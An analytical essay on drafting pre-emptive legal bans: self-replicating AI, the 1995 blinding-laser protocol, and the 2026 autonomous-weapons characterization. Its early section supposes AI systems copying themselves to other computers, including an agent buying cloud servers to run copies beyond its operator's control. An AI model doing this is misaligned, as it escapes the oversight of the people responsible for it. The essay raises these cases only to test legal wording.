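# Writing legal definitions of AI capabilities that do not exist yet

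## What a legal definition does and three ways to write one

Legislatures and treaty conferences sometimes adopt pre-emptive prohibitions, which ban a technology before it is in general use and occasionally before anyone has built it. States have agreed to pre-emptive prohibitions on blinding laser weapons and on hostile modification of the environment, and members of the US Congress have proposed one on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. The drafters must define something they cannot examine. Their wording stays the same while the technology develops, and years later a court or a foreign ministry has to decide whether it covers a machine the drafters did not foresee.

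### What the definition settles

A definition in a statute or treaty sets what a word means within that text. If a park bylaw defines "vehicle" to include skateboards, a skateboard is a vehicle in that park, even if people wouldn't normally call it one. When lawmakers leave a term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions give it its ordinary meaning. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the ordinary meaning of a phrase like "frontier AI" may differ from what specialists mean by it.

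The definition determines whom the law binds and the limits of an agency's authority. An agency given power only over "frontier models" cannot use that power on anything outside the definition of the term. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, notes that the definitions of words such as "developer" and "deployer" often matter as much as the definition of AI itself. Depending on how a law defines those two words, a rule about AI in medicine may apply to the firm that built the model or to the hospital that uses it.

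People also need fair warning of whether their conduct would break the law. Criminal law takes this requirement furthest. *Structuring Techlaw*, by Crootof and Ard, cites the American rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about what a criminal statute covers in favour of the accused. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court similarly requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy.

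Finally, a prosecutor has to prove every element of a definition. If a law bans knives longer than ten centimetres, the prosecutor can prove the length with a ruler, but a ban on knives carried for use as weapons requires evidence of what the carrier intended.

### How courts and states read the words

The general rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that readers must interpret a treaty's words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They may also consider what the parties later agreed and did, and may use the drafting records to confirm a meaning or settle an ambiguous one. Few weapons treaties give a court the final say, so states do most of the interpreting themselves, and they tend to read the treaties narrowly. Crootof and Ard report that William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, argues that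 nobody may legitimately stretch a ban on a particular weapon, because states join such bans only after scrutinizing the definition closely.

Judges can follow a statute's text closely or look to its purpose, and the choice may decide a case about new technology. Leenes, a professor of technology regulation, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court applied a provision protecting an owner's assets to electricity. The court reasoned that people can control, transfer and accumulate electricity, and that it has value, like the goods the provision plainly covered. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives an American example with the opposite result. The agency in charge of employment discrimination said in 1995 that the disability statute protected people with a genetic predisposition to disease. The US Supreme Court, however, read the statute's present-tense verb "limits" as leaving out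 disabilities that are only potential, which seems to exclude those people. Bennett Moses prefers the purposive method, but a drafter of a criminal ban can hardly rely on it, because the rule of lenity favours the narrow reading.

### One ban in four drafts

A technical definition names physical features, a method or a measured quantity. A functional definition names what a thing does, can do or is designed to do. It can use a purpose test, which depends on what the maker or user intends, or a capability test, which depends on what the system can do regardless of intent. An effects-based definition names a result in the world, such as a number of deaths or an area damaged.

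Suppose a legislature wants to ban "AI that can copy itself to other computers without permission" because it fears a program that its operator can't stop by switching off one machine. A technical definition needs a quantity, and a common one in AI law is training compute. A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need about 116 days. Training compute tends to rise with a model's ability, but it measures what went into making the model rather than what the model can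 do.

| Kind of definition | Draft | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | No one may run a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that has access to its own weights and a connection to outside computers. | The count, the access and the connection |
| Functional: purpose test | No one may make or run an AI system designed to copy itself to other computers without their owners' permission. | What the maker or operator intended |
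| Functional: capability test | No one may run an AI system able to copy itself to other computers without their owners' permission. | What the system can do |
| Effects-based | An operator commits an offence if its AI system places working copies of itself on 100 or more computers without their owners' permission. | The copies, their number, the missing permission and the link to the operator |

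The technical draft gives companies the clearest warning, because they can check their own logs and settings before they switch anything on. But the figure of 10²⁶ is a guess about which models are dangerous. If engineers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, the system the draft is meant to cover will fall below the threshold. The wording about weights also leaves a gap. If a model's weights are already on a public download site, a program that runs on that model can spread without access to its own weights. It can have another computer download the public file, then send over its notes and instructions. The draft also forbids a large model that, with everyone's consent, manages its own servers and starts extra copies at busy hours.

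Under the purpose test, that company commits no offense, and whoever writes a malicious self-spreading program is guilty whatever technology the program uses. But the test does not cover accidental self-copying. An assistant built to administer servers might copy itself during an ordinary task, though nobody designed it to. This is close to the central case for anyone worried about loss of control.

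The capability test does cover the accident. But "without permission" describes whether the other computer's owner has agreed, not what the AI system can do. A system that can install itself on a machine with the owner's agreement can usually do the same on any machine for which it has a working password. As assistants get better at routine computer administration, the draft covers more of them, so a ban on a rare danger gradually becomes a ban on competent assistants. "Able" is also unclear until someone specifies which tools the system has, how many attempts it gets and how much coaching it receives.

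An effects-based definition applies regardless of how a system is designed, so a new method of copying cannot evade it, and it leaves harmless systems alone. However, it applies only after the copying has happened, and convicting the operator does not remove copies from machines in a dozen countries. A threshold of one hundred copies would also make ninety-nine lawful.

Some definitions also fail to apply when an AI system has permission to run. An AI agent with a budget could open an account with a cloud company, pay the bill and start a copy of itself there. Because the company has agreed to run the program, the purpose test, the capability test and the effects-based draft do not cover this case. Yet the original operator may have lost control just as thoroughly as if the company had not agreed. Only the technical draft, which does not mention permission, could cover the case, provided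 that the model is large enough and has the access the draft describes.

### Drafting without a specimen

More careful drafting would fix some of these faults but not others. Bennett Moses explains the difference through two philosophers who both wrote of the "open texture" of language. For the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a word like "vehicle" has a core of certain cases, such as a working car, and a fringe of doubtful ones, such as roller skates. Lawmakers can shrink the fringe by listing what is in and what is out. Friedrich Waismann argued that no list is ever enough, because something nobody imagined can always happen. If a finch spontaneously exploded, for example, we might no longer be sure it was a finch. Similarly, a law about a child's "mother" seemed clear until in vitro fertilization made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child. Most statutes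 face this problem only in fringe cases, long after they are passed, but a pre-emptive prohibition faces it in its core cases from the start, because no example of what it prohibits exists yet.

Measurement is a related difficulty. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and finds much dispute over whether existing tests, including exams written for humans, measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. If a law bans an ability that has no accepted test, developers and judges have little basis for deciding whether a system has it. The review uses the term "governance misspecification" for what happens when a law uses a term as a proxy for its real goal and the term later stops matching that goal.

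No one can yet say what a capability that does not exist will be useful for. Software that moves itself off a failing machine might become an ordinary convenience, but until someone sells it, no one will defend it at a hearing. Waiting is risky too, a bind known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, lawmakers know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to control. Crootof and Ard give an example of each problem. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole new regimes for weather modification technologies that never materialised. People recognised the health risks of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists then held off regulation for over fifty years.

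### The debate over technology-neutral law

Many lawyers respond that a law should not name technologies. The US copyright statute, for example, covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that people use the term "technology-neutral" in several different senses. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, sorted out legislators' aims for technology neutrality, which Crootof and Ard summarise as achieving particular effects, treating equivalent conduct alike online and offline, not favouring one technology over another with similar effects, and making the law last.

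The most important aim for a definition in a pre-emptive prohibition is that it lasts, and neutral wording may help with that. Adams and colleagues note that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, lawmakers pushed to modify definitions that listed what an AI system does, to make sure they covered the new models. A definition in a 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, referred instead to automated systems that affect important decisions, and needed no change. This evidence is limited, because Congress did not pass the bill and no court had to apply the definition to a chatbot. But narrow wording has failed in laws that are in force. Bennett Moses cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote with digital tapes in mind, and which has brought copyright owners nothing for the vast amount of copying over the internet.

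The first objection to technology-neutral wording is that it makes rules less clear. Crootof and Ard imagine a series of park rules that forbid, in turn, an AK-47, guns, weapons, and any activity that might hurt others. Each rule covers more future devices than the last but gives visitors less guidance. Bennett Moses points out that a rule requiring anti-lock brakes in every car favours one product. A rule that every car must stop within a set distance on a wet road is fairer, but it would forbid a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. To be fair to every possible car, the legislature would have to write "All must act so as to preserve human life", which no manufacturer could follow. She concludes that drafters should state the most general goal that still works in practice and leave the detail to agencies that can revise it quickly.

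Her second piece of advice is now less persuasive in the United States. It relied partly on courts deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Under that judgment, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but it must do so expressly. Adams and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies at all.

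Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has argued for technology-specific rules because they expire by themselves. As Crootof and Ard report the argument, a law about telephones does not govern the internet, so the legislature has to think again when the technology changes. Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, adds that narrow laws oblige the legislature to define its rules clearly and free agencies to enforce them. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, finds technology-neutral drafting in copyright law "suboptimal and often self-defeating". The argument for expiry has force when a legislature is regulating something familiar and would rather not bind its successors. It is weaker for a ban on something people fear, because the ban would lapse when engineers found another way to do the same thing, which is when people would need it.

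In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes the more radical position that we should mostly do without new statutes. He argues that general rules on fraud, injury and contract have coped with every technology since the printing press, whereas early statutes lock in current designs and protect established firms. He may well be right about ordinary harms. But a claim for damages comes after the injury, and people propose pre-emptive prohibitions mainly where they expect injuries that no payment could repair.

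Much of the disagreement is about who should decide unforeseen cases. Neutral wording leaves them to judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies, while specific wording keeps the decision with the legislature or, for a treaty, the states that signed it. According to Crootof and Ard, governments write weapons treaties narrowly because they do not want to give up future weapons they cannot yet foresee. Koops and Hildebrandt (2013) both favor combining the two approaches. Hildebrandt holds that neutral law needs technology-specific law beside it, and Koops recommends a mixture of abstract and concrete rules that legislators review periodically.

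### When a definition has survived

A definition should meet three conditions to count as a success, which is a stricter standard than an absence of complaints. It must have covered later technology of the kind its drafters feared, without amendment. It must have left lawful technology alone. And states or courts must have actually applied it that way, since a commentator's opinion that the words would reach a new device is only a prediction. The standard applies to the wording, not the whole legal system. If a legislature notices a gap and promptly fills it, the system has worked, but the original definition still fails the standard because it needed amendment.

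Bennett Moses's variations on "no vehicles in the park" show two ways a legal definition can fail. A hovering car that is as noisy and dirty as any other may fall outside the rule because it flies above the park instead of driving through it. This is a loophole, since the car does what the ban was meant to stop but the wording doesn't cover it. The rule does cover a silent, clean car that bounces off pedestrians without hurting them, so it is also over-inclusive. One definition can have both faults, as the technical draft on self-copying AI does.

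A dead letter is a rule in force that nobody has ever applied. It belongs in its own category because it has neither survived nor failed. The absence of cases may mean that the rule deterred everyone, that the technology proved impossible or useless, or that people built it and no one enforced the rule. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the legal record, such as a government's records of why it abandoned a weapons programme.

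## Blinding lasers and the words "specifically designed"

At a conference in Vienna in October 1995, states adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, banning a weapon that a few armies had tested but none had in general use. It is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets states add separate rules for particular weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes it as the first time since 1868, when states renounced small exploding bullets, that a weapon was banned before it was used in battle. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Campaigners for other bans cite it as a model, and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes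 it as a precedent.

Protocol IV defines the lasers it bans by their purpose. Article 1 forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's power or colour. The drafters knew more about their subject than most people who write pre-emptive bans, because prototypes existed and eye specialists understood what a beam does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to the Federation of American Scientists, looking straight into even a weak laser can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, and a stronger one can cause bleeding inside the eye.

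### How the wording narrowed

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). When it raised the subject again in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a draft to the government experts preparing the Vienna conference.

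| Text | Central wording | What would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | No use of lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons" | Meaning to damage eyes, or expecting to |
| ICRC, August 1994 | "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited" | Blinding as a way of fighting, by any means |
| Chairman of the experts, January 1995 | No use of lasers "primarily designed to blind" | Using a weapon made mainly for blinding |
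| US policy, September 1995 | No use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" | Using a weapon made for blinding the naked eye |
| Protocol IV, October 1995 | The US wording, with blinding as the "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions" | Using a weapon that has blinding among its purposes |

The ICRC's sentence is the only one of the five that would cover a blinding weapon that isn't a laser. The ICRC wanted to ban the injury instead of a device, and it deliberately left out intention and foreseeability. Several governments replied that they could accept a ban on blinding people with lasers but not a ban on blinding as such. Many also insisted on protecting the lasers their armies used every day to measure distances and mark targets.

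In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol at all. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of American laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to urge a ban on deliberate blinding. On 1 September the Pentagon reversed its position and announced the policy in the table. The US delegation took the same words to Vienna a few weeks later.

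The delegates could not agree on what "specifically" meant. The Americans said the word covered a laser for which blinding was only one of several functions. The French understood it as "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". This mattered because several new lasers could damage both a gunsight and an eye. On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. The ICRC's delegate argued that a prohibition should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the others to write the American meaning into the text. The other delegates consulted their capitals and agreed by 5 October.

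The added phrase removes the easiest way round the ban, but a prosecutor or a rival government still has to show that blinding was one of the weapon's purposes. Evidence for that would come from sales brochures, military requirements or training manuals, since no one can tell the maker's purpose from the beam itself. According to Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the ICRC who took part in the negotiations, no delegate suggested describing the weapon's technical characteristics, and the ICRC thought the attempt would take too long. Leaving out a technical description was sensible, because the laser weapons that Arkin lists from American programmes of the time ranged from visible light at 500 nanometres to invisible infrared at 980, and designers could have avoided a ban on named wavelengths by choosing another.

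### What the text leaves out

Article 1 protects only "unenhanced vision", which the protocol defines as the naked eye or an eye with corrective devices. The American delegation said corrective devices meant glasses and contact lenses. A soldier who wears glasses therefore has unenhanced vision, while a soldier looking through binoculars or a rifle scope does not. The Americans wanted the phrase so that armies could keep using lasers against enemy optical equipment.

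This makes sense for some equipment. A laser can burn out a camera's sensor without entering anyone's eye. Binoculars are different because the light passes through the lenses into the user's eye, blinding the user and leaving the binoculars unharmed. Binoculars also increase the range at which a laser can blind. Doswald-Beck put that range, for the battlefield lasers of the time, at several hundred metres to a kilometre for the naked eye and several kilometres for someone using optics.

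Article 3 adds that the ban does not cover blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. The reference to optical equipment was added on the evening of 3 October, apparently to win over delegations unhappy with another article. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone through binoculars is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. She seems right about Article 3, but a laser built solely to blind people looking through scopes doesn't need that exemption. It is not designed against unenhanced vision, so Article 1 does not apply to it. VICE's *How the US quietly field tests blinding laser weapons* reaches the same conclusion, and Arkin reports that campaigners in Vienna thought the exemption amounted to no regulation at all.

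The longest argument was about accidental blinding. Besides its rule on weapons, the chairman's draft forbade using any sufficiently strong laser beam against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. Germany answered that delegates should worry about the potential victims, and proposed a ban on ordering anyone to blind. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. The final Article 2 requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training.

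A test based on the designer's purpose can miss the user's purpose, as when a soldier deliberately shines a range-finder into an enemy's eyes. Nobody designed the range-finder to blind, so Article 1 does not apply. The injury is no accident, so Article 3 doesn't excuse it, and only the government's duty to take precautions remains. Doswald-Beck reads that duty as ruling out any order to blind. Several states also declared in Vienna that they understood the protocol to ban blinding as a method of warfare, though no article contains that rule.

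The protocol allows a party to develop, make and stockpile blinding lasers, but not to transfer them. Ten states wanted to ban production and four spoke against it, arguing that a ban would need inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria persuaded the conference to forbid transfers so that a party could not hand the weapon to a state that had not joined.

Finally, the drafters had to say what counts as blind. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. The disability is serious if a person's visual acuity is below 20/200, meaning they can't see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. Austria had taken that figure from the World Health Organization, while the United States proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury.

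Two specialists advised the conference against using either number and recommended describing the disability without a figure. One of them, Professor Marshall, an expert in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that acuity measures how blurred a person's sight is, and that the WHO had developed its definitions largely around cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. It may wipe out central vision, which makes the exact figure irrelevant, or remove parts of the visual field that a letter chart does not test. A few delegations insisted on the figure as a way to establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The delegates put both the description and the figure in the article and noted in their final declaration that a future conference might reconsider the definition, including loss of the field of vision. Article 4 also measures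 acuity with both eyes open, so a person who loses one eye and keeps good sight in the other is not blind under the protocol.

### Real devices against the text

The drafters had two devices to consider. One was the "Portable Laser Disturber", which Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, offered at an arms fair in South-East Asia in the spring of 1995. Its leaflet listed among the major uses "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially those aiming through optical instruments, and added that the beam could also damage electronic sensors. Article 1 probably covers this device, because the company advertised eye injury as a purpose and did not limit it to people using optics, though a defender could have argued that "injure" doesn't mean "permanently blind". The device would have fallen outside the article on the French reading of "specifically", because damaging sensors was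 a second function. Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn the product.

The American device is a harder case. The Laser Countermeasure System, or LCMS, fitted on an M16 rifle, and its manufacturer described its main purpose as finding and jamming enemy optical and electronic sights. On that description it falls outside the ban. But it could blind a person permanently at up to a kilometre, and an Army legal review that Human Rights Watch obtained did not rule out using it to blind people. Arkin describes burning out retinas as part of the weapon's mission. If he is right, blinding was one of its combat functions and Article 1 covered it. Nobody had to decide whether the ban applied, because the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme on 5 October 1995, the day the delegates settled their wording, and announced this a week later. The Army had recently awarded the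 first production contract in a programme it expected to cost $250 million.

Dazzlers came into wide use after the ban. A dazzler shines a bright light, usually green, that briefly overwhelms a person's sight and is meant to cause no lasting harm. In 2006 the US military began fitting them to thousands of rifles in Iraq so that soldiers at checkpoints could warn drivers without shooting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Safer Weapon, With Risks*. Because a beam spreads and weakens with distance, a laser that dazzles at one range can blind at a shorter one. A ban based on capability would therefore have covered most dazzlers, but they fall outside Protocol IV because their makers design them for a temporary effect.

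They have still injured people. Physics Today's *GIs blinded, hospitalized by laser 'friendly fire'* (2009) reported US Army figures for one unit in Iraq, which had recorded 12 incidents involving 14 soldiers since November 2008. One soldier in the unit had lost the sight of one eye. Stars and Stripes' *Military sees rise in eye injuries from lasers* (2009) explained how two permanent injuries happened. One soldier shone his laser at an approaching vehicle through a bulletproof window, and the beam bounced back into his eye. The other was standing guard in a tower when a laser from a convoy arriving at the base hit him. Wood's *Flash -- Sizzle -- Dark Spot* (2012) records that the Army's safety centre received 16 reports of laser eye injuries over fiscal 2009 and 2010. These figures count American soldiers but not the drivers they were aiming at.

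None of these accidents breaches Article 1, and the soldier who lost one eye isn't "blind" under Article 4 if his other eye is sound. The relevant rule is Article 2, and later equipment seems to comply with it better. *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on a laser safety website, describes 1,653 dazzlers that the US Marine Corps ordered in 2018. Each measures the distance to anyone near the beam and lowers its power to an eye-safe level.

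High-energy lasers, which destroy objects by heating them, are also outside the ban. Stone (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* that the US military used one in August 2026 to bring down three drug cartel drones near the Mexican border. According to *US Laser Weapons Deployed In Strait Of Hormuz* (Shrivastav, 2026), the United States had already sent others to the strait to defend against drones. If the light from such a weapon blinded a bystander, Article 3 would treat the injury as incidental. Protocol IV doesn't even forbid a laser designed to kill people, a result that Crootof (2015) calls "morally bizarre" in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*.

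Governments still accuse each other of misusing lasers. The Philippine Coast Guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some Filipino crew members with a laser in February 2023 (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). In November 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) accused the crew of the Russian ship *Yantar* of directing lasers at British pilots who were tracking it. Neither accusation shows a breach of Protocol IV, because neither country alleged permanent blindness and both encounters took place outside any armed conflict between the countries involved. Austria proposed in Vienna that the protocol apply in peacetime too, but the conference agreed only on international and internal armed conflicts. A more serious claim, that a Chinese warship's laser had blinded a Filipino soldier aboard the BRP *Sierra Madre*, spread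 on Facebook in late 2026, but VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) established that it was false.

Blinding lasers may have been used in battle before they were banned in 1995. *Laser blinding weapons* quotes a 1997 CIA document on the war of 1980 to 1988, in which the agency reported that Iraqi lasers had caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers. The agency thought the number was high enough to show that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to cause casualties. But an army that relies on laser range-finders could also injure many eyes by accident, and a casualty count does not show what the lasers were designed to do. A government trying to prove a breach of Article 1 from injuries alone would face the same difficulty.

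### Why no army fields a blinding laser

Many armies could build a blinding laser, yet none had fielded one when Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed the history of weapons bans in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They partly credit the wording of the ban. They argue that states banning a new weapon are unlikely to predict how the technology will develop, so a ban based on what the weapon is intended to do is more likely to succeed than one that depends on technical details. They also think simple bans hold better than conditional ones. For example, rules that allowed submarines and bombers only in some circumstances collapsed in wartime.

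Their other reason for the ban's success is that armies give up little by following it, because a dazzler also puts an enemy out of action for a while. That has more to do with the weapon than with the drafting. Crootof makes the point more strongly. She combined her own list of what makes weapons bans succeed with a similar list by Sean Watts, another scholar of weapons law, and found that blinding lasers had many of the listed traits. States knew exactly what they were giving up, no army depended on the weapon, and other means could often do the same job. On this view, the ban has held because armies didn't much want the weapon.

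The Pentagon's own explanation offers some evidence for this. Jan Lodal, a senior defence official, said in 1995 that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. His second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Arkin reports that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons, and the LCMS had reached production. Scharre and Lamberth also have no doubt that blinding lasers would be militarily useful. But armies had no need that only a blinding laser could meet. They also had mixed results with dazzlers, the substitute. *Treat lasers as weapons, experts say* (Vanklompenberg, 2010) reports that by early 2010 units in Iraq were putting their dazzlers away, partly because of the injuries and partly because commanders had concluded that the lasers weren't working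 well.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* puts more weight on stigma, and suggests that it may have restrained even states that never joined. The best evidence for this is the LCMS, which the Pentagon cancelled even though its official purpose was arguably lawful under the new text. Doswald-Beck observed at the time that states were following the protocol's general aim and not exploiting its exemption for lasers used against optics. Critics have always found the taboo illogical, since the law allows soldiers to kill the people it forbids them to blind. The ICRC's answer is that blindness causes uniquely severe dependence, which an essay on the legal website Just Security dismisses as insensitive to disabled people and medically out of date. Even if the criticism is fair, an illogical taboo can still restrain armies. Self-interest also helped. Experts told the ICRC that blinding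 lasers would be cheap and easy to carry, and that rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most.

The order of events in 1995 suggests that the definition itself did little to restrain states. The United States decided over the summer to give up lasers built to blind, made that its own policy, and then offered the policy to the conference as treaty language. The narrow wording still made agreement possible, because the conference worked by consensus and Britain and the United States would not have accepted a text that put their range-finders at risk. Stigma and the availability of substitutes probably better explain why the agreement has lasted. The wording has never been tested by an army that badly wanted to blind people and could not get the same result another way. Crootof rejects Protocol IV as a model for banning autonomous weapons because she considers those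 weapons uniquely effective, while Human Rights Watch argues that their greater danger makes an early ban more urgent.

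## Autonomous weapons and the missing human

Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that choose their own targets. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on blinding lasers, have been trying to define them since 2014. No physical feature distinguishes these weapons, because the same missile may or may not be autonomous depending on its software and on what its operator did before launch. Most drafts therefore list the steps of an attack and specify that no person carries them out. This is an unusual capability test because half of it concerns the absence of a person.

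According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Under its latest mandate, which ran from 2024 to 2026, the group had to agree on the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between sessions. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

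### The September 2026 wording

Paragraph 25 of the group's report contains what delegates call a "working characterization" of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The characterization appears below, phrase by phrase.

| Words of paragraph 25 | What they settle | What they leave open |
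|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Sensors, software and launcher can form one system even if they sit on different vehicles | Which parts of a large network belong to the system |
| "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The system must be able to do all three | Whether an autonomous mode counts when it is switched off |
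| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The system must be able to kill | How this fits uses that kill nobody |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | A person who does one of the three jobs takes the system outside | How much that person has to do |

The verbs in the definition changed with almost every draft. In November 2024, a weapon had to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target to count as autonomous (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By September 2025 the chair's text had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists "identify" among the most disputed issues of that session. The word was back by December, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and it stayed. Joining three verbs with "and" narrows the definition. If a soldier identifies ten vehicles as enemy tanks and lets the software choose which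 to hit, a person has done the identifying, so the weapon is arguably not autonomous.

Software that recommends targets for a person to approve falls into a similar gap. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the rolling text did not cover such tools, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An officer who approves a list of targets after glancing at it for a few seconds has intervened, at least formally. The group's requirements for human judgement and control apply only to weapons that meet the definition, so even a cursory approval can exempt a system from them, though the ordinary laws of war still apply.

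Sari's main worry is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. That wording seemed to exclude, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the phrase could make a sensor part of a weapon system merely because it might feed into an attack, and governments might then have to review the sensor's legality as they do for new weapons.

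On 4 September, before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph, and the United Nations transcript shows no delegation objecting. He said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on its design purpose or primary function. The drafters of Protocol IV made the opposite choice with "specifically designed". Ireland had opposed any reference to design because it saw this as a loophole, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August debate.

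The chair's reading also covers the words about loss of life, which were added late. South Korea had suggested adding lethal force to the opening sentence. New Zealand warned that this would need a clear understanding that "lethal" describes what the weapon can do, since a particular attack may only destroy equipment. The chair confirmed this by stating that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon that can kill counts even when it strikes an empty radar post.

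Finally, the paragraph excludes systems that attack only a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick out every member of the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but explained that it means a grouping that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A drone sent against one column of trucks may therefore choose which truck to hit and still fall outside the definition. If the attackers give the system only a category, such as "tanks", and it finds the tanks itself, the system is autonomous.

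### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Defense Department's directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. If an operator has selected the individual target or specific group of targets, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, which is close to the exclusion in paragraph 25. The directive is an internal policy that bans nothing outright but determines which projects need approval from senior officials.

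The ICRC's position paper (2026) starts from nearly the same words and adds how the strike comes about. After activation, something in the environment triggers the weapon by matching a general "target profile", so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what it will hit. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, had explained the term as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. For a weapon that attacks radars, the profile is a kind of radio signal, and any transmitter whose signal matches becomes a target.

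These two definitions and paragraph 25 all cover weapons that armed forces already have. Heller (2023) points out that weapons with a fully autonomous mode already exist and that forces have used them offensively. Governments can accept this coverage only because none of the three definitions leads to a ban on everything it describes. The main prohibition in the draft that went into the September session covered weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

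The Red Cross considered that too little. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterization "workable and principled" but asked for a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people. It also asked that the rest be restricted to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It reasoned that a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and commuters by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military target. The chair's earlier drafts had contained the restriction on targets, but it was gone by August.

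### Definitions that describe almost nothing

Britain long used a much more demanding definition. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose its own course of action to bring about a desired state, which would in effect make it self-aware. No weapon of the time came near this, so the ministry could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while it operated systems that would have counted as autonomous under the American directive. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

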